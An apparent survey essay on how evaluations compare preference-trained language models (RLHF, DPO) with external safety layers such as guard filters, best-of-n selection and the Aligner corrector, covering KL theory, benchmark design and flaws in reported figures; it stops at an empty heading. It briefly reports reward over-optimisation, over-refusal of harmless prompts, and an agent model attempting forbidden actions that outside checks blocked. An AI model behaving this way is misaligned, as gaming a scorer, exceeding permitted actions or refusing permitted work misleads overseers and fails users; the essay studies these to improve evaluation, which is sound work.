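# Comparing preference-trained language models with externally corrected ones: how the evaluations are designed and what they show

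## What is being compared, and what a fair test needs

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Developers can try to make its answers safer or more truthful in two broad ways. One is preference training, which trains the network further on judgments of which answers people prefer. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The other is to leave the weights alone and add an external correction layer, which is software around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a second model that rewrites bad answers. A model together with its correction layers is a composed system.

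Testing whether preference training or external correction works better is difficult because two published systems rarely differ only in which one they use. They also tend to differ in the underlying network, the training data, the prompts and the scoring method, and any of these can affect the results more than the choice between preference training and external correction.

### How a pretrained network becomes an assistant

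A network that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. It may well continue a question with five more questions, because many web pages look like that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a network of this kind, into InstructGPT. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that scores how much a person would like a given answer to a prompt. Finally, the language model wrote answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language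 model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers usually add a penalty during reinforcement learning for moving too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. The paper's method, DPO, pursues the same mathematical objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), avoiding a reward model is attractive in practice because a badly trained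 one can spoil everything that depends on it. Both methods still depend on the same kind of human comparisons.

When comparing preference training with external correction, it is more useful to define the "base model" as the model before either treatment than as the raw pretrained network, which is how many papers use the term. The model before treatment may be the raw network or the model after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers prompt it. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Better prompting of the untreated model therefore removed a good part of the apparent effect of training.

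### Where external correction can sit

Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, draw the line between the treatments by asking whether the weights change. External correction leaves them as they are and intervenes when a request arrives. It can do so at several points, and one request is enough to show how they differ. Suppose a householder asks whether mixing bleach with ammonia will clear wasps out of an attic, and suppose the base model's draft answer is yes, with proportions. (The mixture gives off toxic gas.)

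An input filter examines the question before the model runs. If it classifies the question as dangerous, the householder gets a stock refusal and no warning about the gas. If it classifies the question as ordinary pest control, the householder gets the bad draft. Many input filters are guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues propose a softer variant for requests that their guard does not block: it attaches a short risk report to the question, so that the model has information about the hazard when it answers.

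An output filter judges the model's draft together with the question. Its task is easier here because the draft states the proportions, but it can only replace the draft with a refusal. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the common arrangement as a prompt filter, then the model, then an output filter, with both filters under time limits too tight for long chains of reasoning.

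In selection, the model writes several answers, say eight, a scorer ranks them, and the householder receives the top one. This helps if at least one of the eight warns against the mixture and does nothing if all eight recommend it. The scorer can be the same reward model that RLHF uses. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used their preference models (their name for reward models) both as the training signal and to rank finished samples, so the two treatments are less distinct than they first appear.

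A corrector takes in the question and the draft answer and writes a new answer, such as one that warns the user not to mix the chemicals because the gas can injure them, and suggests calling a pest controller. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tested correctors trained to return safe answers unchanged and repair unsafe ones. When asked to say only whether an answer was harmful, yes or no, two of these correctors nearly always produced a revised answer instead. The team had to infer the verdict from how closely the output matched the input, which shows that a test built for filters can fit a corrector badly.

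The last option is to check facts against sources. The checker splits the draft into claims, looks each one up in a source such as a poison-control page, and corrects or removes what the source contradicts. It can't check claims that the sources don't cover. Some search-based systems combine retrieved evidence with human feedback, so they don't belong wholly to either treatment. WebGPT and GopherCite, which Bai and colleagues mention, are examples.

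### Helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness

Most evaluators start from short definitions of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but what they count is narrower than those definitions. In the wording Ouyang and colleagues adopt, a helpful model helps users solve their task, an honest one does not fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless one does not cause physical, psychological or social harm.

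To measure helpfulness, evaluators mostly show people, or a language model acting as judge, two answers and ask which is better. To measure harmlessness, they send prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a scorer counts as successful. Azmat and colleagues separate plain harmful requests from jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get round the model's refusals. Honesty is harder to measure because it concerns how a model's output relates to what the model internally represents, so evaluators usually settle for truthfulness, meaning whether the statements are correct. A correct answer can be one that is true of the world, which question sets such as TruthfulQA test, or one that is faithful to a document the user supplied. On the second measure, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information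 in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3.

None of these scores means much alone. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) gives each response to a harmful prompt 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. A program that answered every prompt with "I can't help with that" would score a perfect 1.00. It would also never state a falsehood, which is why Ouyang and colleagues report answers that are both truthful and informative. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in their reward models. A model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), one form of safety training raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2%.

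A system can also score well on harmlessness because it is incompetent. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), an industry safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, describes a pilot test on images in which some open systems looked "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A fair comparison therefore reports at least an operating point (the rates at which a system stops harmful requests and refuses harmless ones) and preferably some measure of answer quality.

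### The crossed design

The cleanest way to separate the effects of preference training and an external correction layer is to test the same base model with neither, with each alone, and with both, using the same layer each time. Which two of these four versions to compare depends on the question being asked.

| Pair of cells | Question the difference answers |
|---|---|
| Base alone and base plus layer | What does the layer do by itself? |
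| Base alone and preference-trained alone | What does preference training do by itself? |
| Base plus layer and preference-trained alone | Which is better if a developer can have only one? |
| Preference-trained alone and preference-trained plus layer | What does the layer add to a trained model? |
| Base plus layer and preference-trained plus layer | What does training add once the layer is there? |

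The one remaining pair, neither treatment against both, gives the total effect and no way of dividing the credit.

Full grids are uncommon, but *WildGuard* (2024), which introduces a guard model of the same name, includes something close to one. It tests Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a version with additional safety tuning, each with and without the guard model checking prompts and responses. The test uses 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all adversarial in style. Each entry below gives the attack success rate, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

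| | No filter | WildGuard filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 | 79.8% / 0.0% | 2.4% / 0.4% |
| Tulu 2 with safety tuning | 2.3% / 1.2% | 0.7% / 1.7% |

The filter and the safety tuning perform almost equally well. They differ by two prompts out of 2,000 in attack success and by two out of 250 in needless refusals. Using both gives more protection than using either alone, but the gain is limited. The filter let through about 3% of the attacks that worked on plain Tulu 2 but about 30% of those that worked on the tuned version, which suggests that attacks that get past one are more likely to get past the other.

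This comparison has three limitations. First, this Tulu 2 had already been through DPO, so the "untreated" row is a preference-trained model, and the grid compares a filter with extra safety tuning rather than with preference training itself. Second, the safety tuning used the training portion of the same dataset whose validation portion supplied the test, which gave it a considerable advantage. Third, the result depends on the filter. When Llama-Guard2 replaced WildGuard, attacks on plain Tulu 2 still succeeded 53.1% of the time. The stricter of two Aegis guards reduced that to 12.4% but refused 16.0% of the harmless prompts.

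By this standard, comparing a commercial chatbot with an open model that has a filter attached does not settle any of the questions in the table, because the two sides have different base models and different training, and the chatbot may have filters of its own. In tests by Naphade and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, while Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, scored 0.64. But moderation software at the commercial companies' interfaces had blocked every attack prompt before it reached GPT-5.5 or Claude, so the perfect scores are no evidence about those models' own behaviour or the training behind it. They are also weak evidence about the moderation software, because the benchmark did not measure how often the software blocks innocent requests.

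Testing the whole system is still right for someone choosing a product. Ghosh and colleagues insist that their results describe only systems. They advise users of open models to run them with the safety filters their providers supply, and they forbid developers to advertise a result for a system whose weights, system prompt or safety features differ from those tested. But a system's score can hide how the model inside it behaves. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counted the forbidden actions a model attempted separately from those that took effect. In one condition, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and succeeded in 41%, because outside checks stopped the other attempts.

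Few developers use one treatment without the other. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) notes that most production applications need guardrails on top of a model that already has alignment training. The useful comparisons for developers are therefore the last two in the table, which measure what each treatment adds to the other. A study that only compares the two treatments head to head leaves these out.

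### What to hold equal

A fair test needs results in all four cells, with the same base model, training data, prompts, decoding settings, inference budget and evaluator in each. If any of these differ, the researchers have to show that the difference does not matter.

A fair test has to account for the base model of the guard or corrector as well as that of the preference-trained model. *TRACE* (2026) found that guard models built on larger networks of the same family detected unsafe content better. It also found that, of two guards built on Qwen3-8B, the one trained on 2.80 million examples consistently beat the one trained on 1.19 million, though the two datasets presumably differ in more than size. A study that compares a small preference-trained model with a layer built on a much stronger network may end up measuring the difference in strength between the networks.

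Training data is easier to equalise between two training methods than between training and filtering. *SafeGene* (2026) gives every method that needs safety data the same 3,000 examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reran a competing method on its own set of prompts because the original had used fewer, and still had the lower average harm rate, at 4.50% against 11.50%. For a model and a filter, the nearest equivalent would be to train both from the same human judgments, used as preference pairs for the model and as safe or unsafe labels for the filter.

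Equal prompts means that the models get the same user requests, though the wording around those requests can differ. Azmat and colleagues gave correctors the templates from their training and tuned the other models' prompts for best performance. That seems reasonable if both sides get comparable effort. Decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words and how long its answer can be, need to match because the same model can refuse on one draw and comply on the next. Bai and colleagues drew 17 answers to each of their sample prompts and printed the one with the median preference-model score. Printing the highest-scoring answer would have made the model look better than it typically is and added a selection layer.

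The inference budget is the computation used for each answer, and external layers tend to use more of it. Choosing among eight drafts takes about eight times as much generation as writing one. In *COMPASS* (2026), filters around search agents reduced harmful answers only a little and made the pipeline take up to 11.6 times as long on one benchmark. (The paper proposes a rival training method, which left little incentive to find the fastest filter.) To account for such overhead, Azmat and colleagues record the time to a complete answer and peak memory alongside quality. A stricter test would also let the preference-trained model use the same extra computation, for example on several drafts of its own.

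The same evaluator, with the same instructions, has to score every cell, and it has to be independent of the layer under test. If a guard model serves as both filter and scorer in one experiment, any harmful answer it fails to recognise gets through the filter and then counts as safe. *WildGuard* avoided this in its grid by having GPT-4 label the responses.

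## Theory: training and filtering as changes to the same base model

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Preference training changes these probabilities by changing the model's weights. A filter leaves the weights alone, but by discarding some drafts it changes how likely the user is to see each answer. Theorists can therefore describe both with the same mathematics, and in simple cases they can say exactly which filter and which training would produce the same behaviour.

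### The objective of preference training

The usual measure of how far a treatment has moved the model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer from the changed model has one probability under that model and another under the base model. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the changed model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the changed model gives more answers that are rare under the base model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

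Preference training pays the model for answers that score well and charges it for moving away from the base. Write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training then looks for the π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over the trained model's answers and β is the price of one nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what would happen without the second term. The best possible model would give only the highest-scoring answer, every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the second term, the optimum is

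π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy π* gives each answer its base probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z, the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. It is optimal because the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Since β log Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π equals π*. The model stays close to the base when β is large, and the reward dominates when β is small.

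### A filter as reweighting

Suppose that a filter checks each draft from the base model, and that the system draws a new draft whenever the filter rejects one. If c(y) is the chance that the filter accepts answer y, the user receives y with probability

π₀(y) · c(y) / Z

where Z is now the share of all drafts that the filter accepts. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives this formula for filters that screen out toxic text. It has the same form as the optimum of preference training, with the acceptance chance in place of exp(r/β). A resampling filter therefore does what ideal preference training would do with a reward of β log c(y), as long as no acceptance chance is exactly zero.

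A perfect filter accepts every acceptable answer and nothing else. It raises the probability of each accepted answer by the same factor, so the KL divergence of its output from the base model's is minus the logarithm of the probability that the base model gave to acceptable answers. This is 0.69 nats if half the drafts are acceptable and 4.6 nats if one in a hundred is. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that no other system that always meets the constraint can stay closer to the base model. But filtering takes extra computation, since the system needs an average of two drafts per answer when half are acceptable and a hundred when one in a hundred is.

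### One prompt worked through

In an example with invented numbers, the householder asks about mixing bleach and ammonia, and the base model gives a good answer 50% of the time, a harmful one 20%, a refusal 10% and a useless one 20%. A filter passes 95% of harmless drafts, including refusals, and 10% of harmful ones, so it accepts 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.78 of all drafts. Harmful drafts are 0.02 / 0.78, or 2.6%, of those accepted.

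| | Base | Filter, resampling | Filter, substituting a refusal | Perfect filter, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 60.9% | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| Harmful | 20% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Refusal | 10% | 12.2% | 31.5% | 12.5% |
| Useless | 20% | 24.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% |
| KL from base, in nats | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The same base model could instead be trained with a reward of 1 for any harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. The optimum matches the resampling column exactly if exp(1/β) equals 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which means a β of about 0.44. Nobody could then tell from the answers to this prompt alone which treatment had produced them.

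The trained model still gives harmful answers 2.6% of the time, which is the rate that maximizes the objective at this β. The objective is 0.80 for the base model, 0.91 for the optimum and 0.90 for a model that never gives a harmful answer. Removing the remaining harmful answers would increase the KL penalty by more than it would increase the reward. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers can lower β, and as β approaches zero the optimum approaches the perfect filter.

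Most deployed output filters, however, replace a rejected draft with a stock refusal instead of resampling. Our filter rejects 22% of drafts, and another 9.5% are refusals that pass, so replacement brings refusals to 31.5%. Harmful answers fall slightly further, to 2.0%, but good answers become rarer than in the base model. The KL divergence, counting all refusals as one answer, doubles to 0.28 nats. Resampling with a somewhat stricter filter could have reached the same 2.0% with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Preference training could also reproduce the filter that substitutes refusals, but with the same β, the reward for a refusal would have to be about 0.53 higher than the reward for a good answer. Few developers would ask their raters to prefer refusals in this way. The choice between resampling and refusing can therefore matter more than the choice between filtering and training.

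The match also depended on a very crude reward. Human raters would score a useful warning above a useless answer, and training on their scores would shift probability from the useless answer to the warning. The filter raises the probability of both by the same factor because it only tests for harm. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, but many comparisons between trained and filtered models mix up the two. If the trained model learned from general preferences and the filter from safety labels, they have different targets, and that alone may cause a difference in the results.

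Using both treatments multiplies the weights. If the filter caught a random 90% of harmful answers each time, adding it to the trained model would reduce harm from 2.6% to about 0.3%. If the filter instead always caught the same 90%, and training used its verdicts as the reward, most of the harmful answers left after training would be ones the filter misses, so adding it would achieve little. The grid in *WildGuard* fell between these extremes, since the filter still stopped most of the attacks that succeeded against the tuned model, but a smaller share than it stopped on the plain model.

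### Choosing the best of n answers

A filter gives a yes or no, while selection uses a graded score. Returning the highest-scoring of n drafts, known as best-of-n selection, is also a reweighting of the base model, and researchers have long put its KL divergence at

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.20 nats for eight drafts and 5.9 for a thousand. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However large n is, the most that selection can do is return the better one every time, which costs log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. In the bleach example, if each of the four kinds of answer were a single fixed text, choosing the best of eight would cost 0.67 nats and not 1.20. The formula is accurate when each individual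 text is so unlikely that the n drafts will almost certainly all differ. That is reasonable for an essay and wrong for a question like the capital of France.

Beirami and colleagues also bound how often the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the base model, as judged by the same reward model. The rate is at most n/(n + 1), because the best of n + 1 answers drawn from the same model has n chances in n + 1 of being among the n drafts. For eight drafts that is 89%. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compared best-of-n's win rate with the highest any method could reach at the same KL divergence and found a gap of less than one percentage point. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that, in its simplified setting, best-of-n also comes close to the optimum of KL-constrained reinforcement learning as answers get longer.

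A resampling filter can also use a graded score, by accepting the first draft that scores above a threshold. By Beirami and colleagues' formulas, a threshold filter that diverges from the base model by the same 1.20 nats wins about 85% of the time, slightly less than best-of-eight, but needs only 3.3 drafts on average. The ranking can therefore reverse depending on whether an evaluation matches the methods on divergence, which favors selection, or on average number of drafts, which favors the filter.

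### Why researchers plot reward against KL

Every method here has an adjustable setting: β or the number of training steps for reinforcement learning, n for selection, and the threshold for a filter. A single score depends as much on that setting as on the quality of the method. In the bleach example, the leaky filter left 2.6% harm and the perfect one left none, but both lie on the same curve, traced by lowering β with the same 0-or-1 reward. The substituting filter lies off that curve because it moves the model further than necessary for the harm it removes, a difference visible only when the whole curve is plotted.

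KL is the horizontal axis because it is a proxy for how much a method may have damaged the base model's abilities. Beirami and colleagues give the usual reasoning that a model close to the base has probably kept most of those abilities. A method is then better if it earns more reward at the same KL. Published curves that use the log n formula slightly understate how well best-of-n performs, since the true KL is never larger than the formula's value and is sometimes much smaller.

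### Optimising against an imperfect scorer

The analysis so far has assumed the true reward. In practice, the reward comes from a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgments, and the harder a system optimises for that model's score, the more it favours answers that the model overrates. This problem, called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking, affects both training and selection.

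Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of overoptimisation, using GPT-3 models. Human labels cost too much for an experiment of this size, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the labels instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

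The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It worked like stopping early, although the team warned that this could depend on their settings.

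Gao and colleagues also compared the two methods and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so best-of-n looked much better on the usual plot of score against KL. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, since a model can drift in ways that affect neither score. That seems right to me for deciding which method is better, but a KL curve is still useful for tuning one method and for showing how much a treatment has changed besides the reward.

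Later work confirms the rise and fall but disagrees about how good best-of-n is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO-style methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, and they saw accuracy rise and then fall on school mathematics problems. They also proved that the scorer's error and the base model's coverage of good answers (roughly, how much probability it already gives them) limit how well any method that draws and scores answers can perform. A more cautious selection rule reaches this limit, but best-of-n falls short of it under realistic conditions.

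Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n more favorably than Huang and colleagues did because they use different measures. Huang and colleagues used the average true reward and the scorer's squared error. Sriraman and Block argue that nobody observes a true numerical reward for a chat answer, only which of two answers people prefer. They show that best-of-n is optimal in win rate if the scorer usually orders pairs correctly and n is well chosen. A badly chosen n still leads to reward hacking, so a fair test has to tune n on held-out prompts and tune the trained model's β and stopping point just as carefully.

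The amount of preference data also matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the gain in true reward that grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The proof holds however the system uses the comparisons, so it covers both weight changes and selection. It assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, which rules out most of what a real reward model learns by generalising. The paper also reports an updated version of Gao's experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-log curve fitted the best scores closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though for that proxy a plain logarithm did almost as well, at 0.990. On either curve,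 each doubling of the data adds little. An evaluation in which one system had twice the preference data of the other may therefore be less distorted than it looks, but a hundredfold difference is still a problem.

None of this settles whether best-of-n beats RLHF in practice. Aouad and colleagues simulated ideal training by reweighting a fixed pool of answers instead of training a language model against their proxies. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) used a trained model and found that, with enough drafts and a strong preference model, best-of-n on a supervised Llama 3 matched the win rate of a Llama 3 trained with DPO. But the DPO model had been trained on two of the three datasets in the test, and the paper calls the comparison on those two unfair.

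### Where the shared description breaks down

In practice, training does not reach the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common reinforcement learning algorithms optimise approximations of the objective above. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often preference-trained models give the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Many well-regarded models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of what perfect optimisation would achieve, and DPO rarely corrected pairs that the starting model had ranked incorrectly. A resampling filter has no such gap because it samples exactly from its reweighted distribution, even if some of its verdicts are wrong.

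Kim and colleagues use this to argue for combining training and filtering. Fine-tuning never brings the probability of a text to exactly zero, so it cannot guarantee that a model will avoid a forbidden word, but a filter that checks for the word can. They also prove, under the standard assumption that P is not equal to NP, that for some constraints no ordinary language model can reproduce the output of a perfect filter. The proof uses a contrived case in which the text must correctly solve a hard puzzle, so it is weak evidence of how close training can come in everyday use. They propose training the model towards the filtered distribution and then filtering what it writes, which keeps the guarantee and discards fewer drafts. The guarantee holds only if the check never makes mistakes, and a guard model that judges harm can make them.

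KL does not measure harm either. Suppose a change to a model raises the rate at which it gives dangerous instructions from one in a thousand answers to one in a hundred. If nothing else shifts, the KL divergence is about 0.014 nats, a tenth of the divergence the filter caused in the bleach example while making the system safer. A small KL divergence suggests that general abilities are intact, but it is almost no evidence about rare, serious failures, which evaluators need to count directly.

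The last limit is the range of answers the base model can produce. Filtering and ideal preference training both multiply the base model's probabilities, so neither can produce an answer whose probability is zero. Actual models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is the computation needed to find rare answers. If the base model warns about the gas once in a million drafts, a filter needs around a million drafts to find the warning. Training can make the warning common if the reward favours it strongly enough, but the model must first produce the warning during training or learn it from examples that someone else wrote.

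A corrector such as Aligner, which rewrites another model's answers, is not restricted in this way. It can add a warning that the base model would never have written, because it generates text from its own weights. The KL divergence from the base may then be very large or infinite even when the new answer is better, so the corrector can't be placed sensibly on the reward-against-KL plot. Comparing a corrector with preference training requires measuring the final answers directly and checking how much of the improvement comes from knowledge that the corrector had and the base model lacked.

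## A controlled experiment: one corrector against RLHF and DPO

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported an early direct test of this kind in *Aligner*. The Peking University team trained a corrector, also called Aligner, and compared Alpaca-7B plus the corrector with copies of Alpaca-7B that they had tuned with RLHF and DPO. Alpaca-7B is an open model with 7 billion parameters that learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. It had no safety training, so it counts as a base model in the sense used here. The models are now several generations old, so the study's margins are poor evidence about current systems. Its design is still worth following in detail because both treatments start from the same model and learn from the same data.

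### Learning to copy, then to edit

The training data are triples of a question x, an original answer yₒ and a corrected answer y꜀. The corrector is an ordinary language model that receives the question and the original answer, with an instruction to make the answer more helpful and harmless. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

−E[log μ(y꜀ | yₒ, x)]

where μ is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer and E is the average over the triples. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the draft added to the input. It needs no reward model, no reinforcement learning and no access to the weights of the model that wrote the draft.

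The team collected 27,000 questions, had several open models answer them, and ended up with about 50,000 triples. GPT-4 wrote about 56% of the corrections, human annotators 35% and Llama2-70B-Chat 9%. The paper gives 43%, 27% and 7%, apparently as shares of the raw data before filtering. The team instructed GPT-4 to neutralise harmful content with as few changes as possible and to leave harmless answers alone. The annotators first wrote a safe answer, then one that was both safe and helpful.

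A corrector that rewrites everything would spoil good drafts, so the team first trained it to copy, using triples in which the "corrected" answer was the original. They recommend warming up on about 10,000 such examples before training on real corrections.

The evidence for that figure is weak. An anonymous early version of *Aligner* compares correctors given different amounts of warm-up, reporting wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons. For harmlessness on one test with Alpaca-7B, the corrector with no warm-up lost to the one warmed up on 1,000 examples by 47.1%, and that one lost to the one warmed up on 5,000 by 46.7%. Yet the corrector with no warm-up lost to the 5,000-example one by only 46.6%. These figures are close to the corrector's 47.0% gain over Alpaca's uncorrected answers on the same test. The other rows show similar matches, so the team may have compared the correctors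 with uncorrected answers by mistake.

### The head-to-head

For the main comparison, Ji and colleagues tuned copies of Alpaca-7B by SFT, RLHF and DPO. They left another copy untouched and had the corrector rewrite its answers. They trained on their own triples and, for the comparison with RLHF and DPO, also on three public sets of preference pairs. The corrector learns from a preference pair by turning the rejected answer into the preferred one.

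GPT-4 and human annotators then compared the two systems' answers to each prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The score is the net win rate

ω = (N_w − N_l) / (N_w + N_l + N_e) × 100%

where N_w, N_l and N_e are the numbers of wins, losses and ties for the corrected answers. Each entry below gives the corrector's net win rate for helpfulness, then for harmlessness.

| Training data | Against SFT | Against RLHF | Against DPO |
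|---|---|---|---|
| The team's triples | +23.1% / +0.4% | +24.4% / +21.9% | +49.1% / +0.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | not reported | +8.7% / +8.8% | +33.3% / +27.0% |
| HH-RLHF | not reported | +9.6% / +3.4% | +5.6% / +30.9% |
| UltraFeedback | not reported | +25.5% / +13.1% | +27.2% / +6.1% |

Every figure favours the corrector, but those in the first row depend on the choice of test prompts. The published row contains only results from HarmfulQA, from which the team drew 700 harmful questions. The early version of *Aligner* also reports separate results for BeaverTails, which has 700 prompts across 14 categories of harm. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness margin over RLHF is almost the same, at +21.7%, but the helpfulness margin is +0.3%, a surplus of two prompts in 700, instead of +24.4%. The helpfulness margin also shrinks from +23.1% to +2.4% over SFT and from +49.1% to +24.0% over DPO.

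In the first row, the corrector's harmlessness margin is three prompts over SFT and one prompt over DPO. On the team's own data, plain imitation (SFT) therefore made Alpaca about as harmless as the corrector did. RLHF was the weak baseline on that data, while DPO was the weaker one for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The margins vary more than they should if correction were simply the better method, probably in part because the baselines differed in how well they suited their training data.

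"Helpfulness" also has a narrow meaning on these tests. The prompts are mostly requests that a cautious model might refuse, and GPT-4 judged helpfulness under instructions to disregard safety. A short refusal will tend to lose to a safe answer with more explanation, and can also lose to a dangerous one. The head-to-head comparison doesn't measure how often either system refuses innocent questions.

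### How much of a margin could be chance

To put an interval around a net win rate, count each win as +1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1. If p_w and p_l are the shares of wins and losses among n prompts, the average is p_w − p_l, and its standard error is

√[(p_w + p_l − (p_w − p_l)²) / n]

Suppose a system wins 30% of 700 comparisons and loses 23%. Its net win rate is +7%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from about +1.6% to +12.4%. With no ties, +7% would mean 53.5% wins and 46.5% losses, and the interval would run from −0.4% to +14.4%, which includes zero. Readers therefore need the number of ties as well as the net win rate. The instructions to GPT-4 discouraged ties, which tends to widen the interval.

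Ji and colleagues give the counts for a different comparison, between Llama2-7B-Chat with the corrector and the larger Llama2-13B-Chat without it. For harmlessness on HarmfulQA, the smaller model with the corrector had 285 wins, 357 ties and 58 losses, a net win rate of +32.4% with an interval of about +27.8% to +37.0%.

Under the most cautious assumption, that there were no ties, the head-to-head comparison on 700 prompts has a margin of error of up to 7.4 points. If every figure in the table comes from a test of that size, thirteen of the eighteen are clearly above zero, and the other five could be due to chance. These margins account only for the choice of prompts, not for a biased judge or for how the results would change if the team retrained each model with a different random seed.

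### One set of results, two headlines

Ji and colleagues also applied the corrector to 11 models without retraining it for any of them. The 7-billion-parameter version had these average net win rates over the uncorrected answers:

| Test of helpfulness | Average over 11 models |
|---|---|
| Empathy in replies to emotional messages | +82.5% |
| Summaries of dialogues | +55.2% |
| Answers to BeaverTails prompts | +27.6% |
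| Answers to HarmfulQA prompts | +16.1% |

The original abstract of *Aligner* (2024) gave the average gain in helpfulness as 21.9%, the mean of the last two rows. The later version's abstract gives 68.9%, the mean of the first two rows, though the body of that version still gives 21.9%. The early anonymous version already contained all four averages, so the figure in the abstract tripled without any change in these results. The mean of all four is 45.4%.

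The 68.9% is especially misleading beside the abstract's 23.8% for harmlessness, because the second figure comes from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. A reader could conclude that the corrector made answers to the same prompts both 68.9% more helpful and 23.8% safer. On the prompts where the team measured both, the figures are 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness. Both are surpluses of wins over losses, not percentage increases in quality.

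The averages also hide some losses. On HarmfulQA, correction made the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat less helpful by a net 5.7% and those of Llama2-70B-Chat by 6.6%.

### What correction adds after preference training

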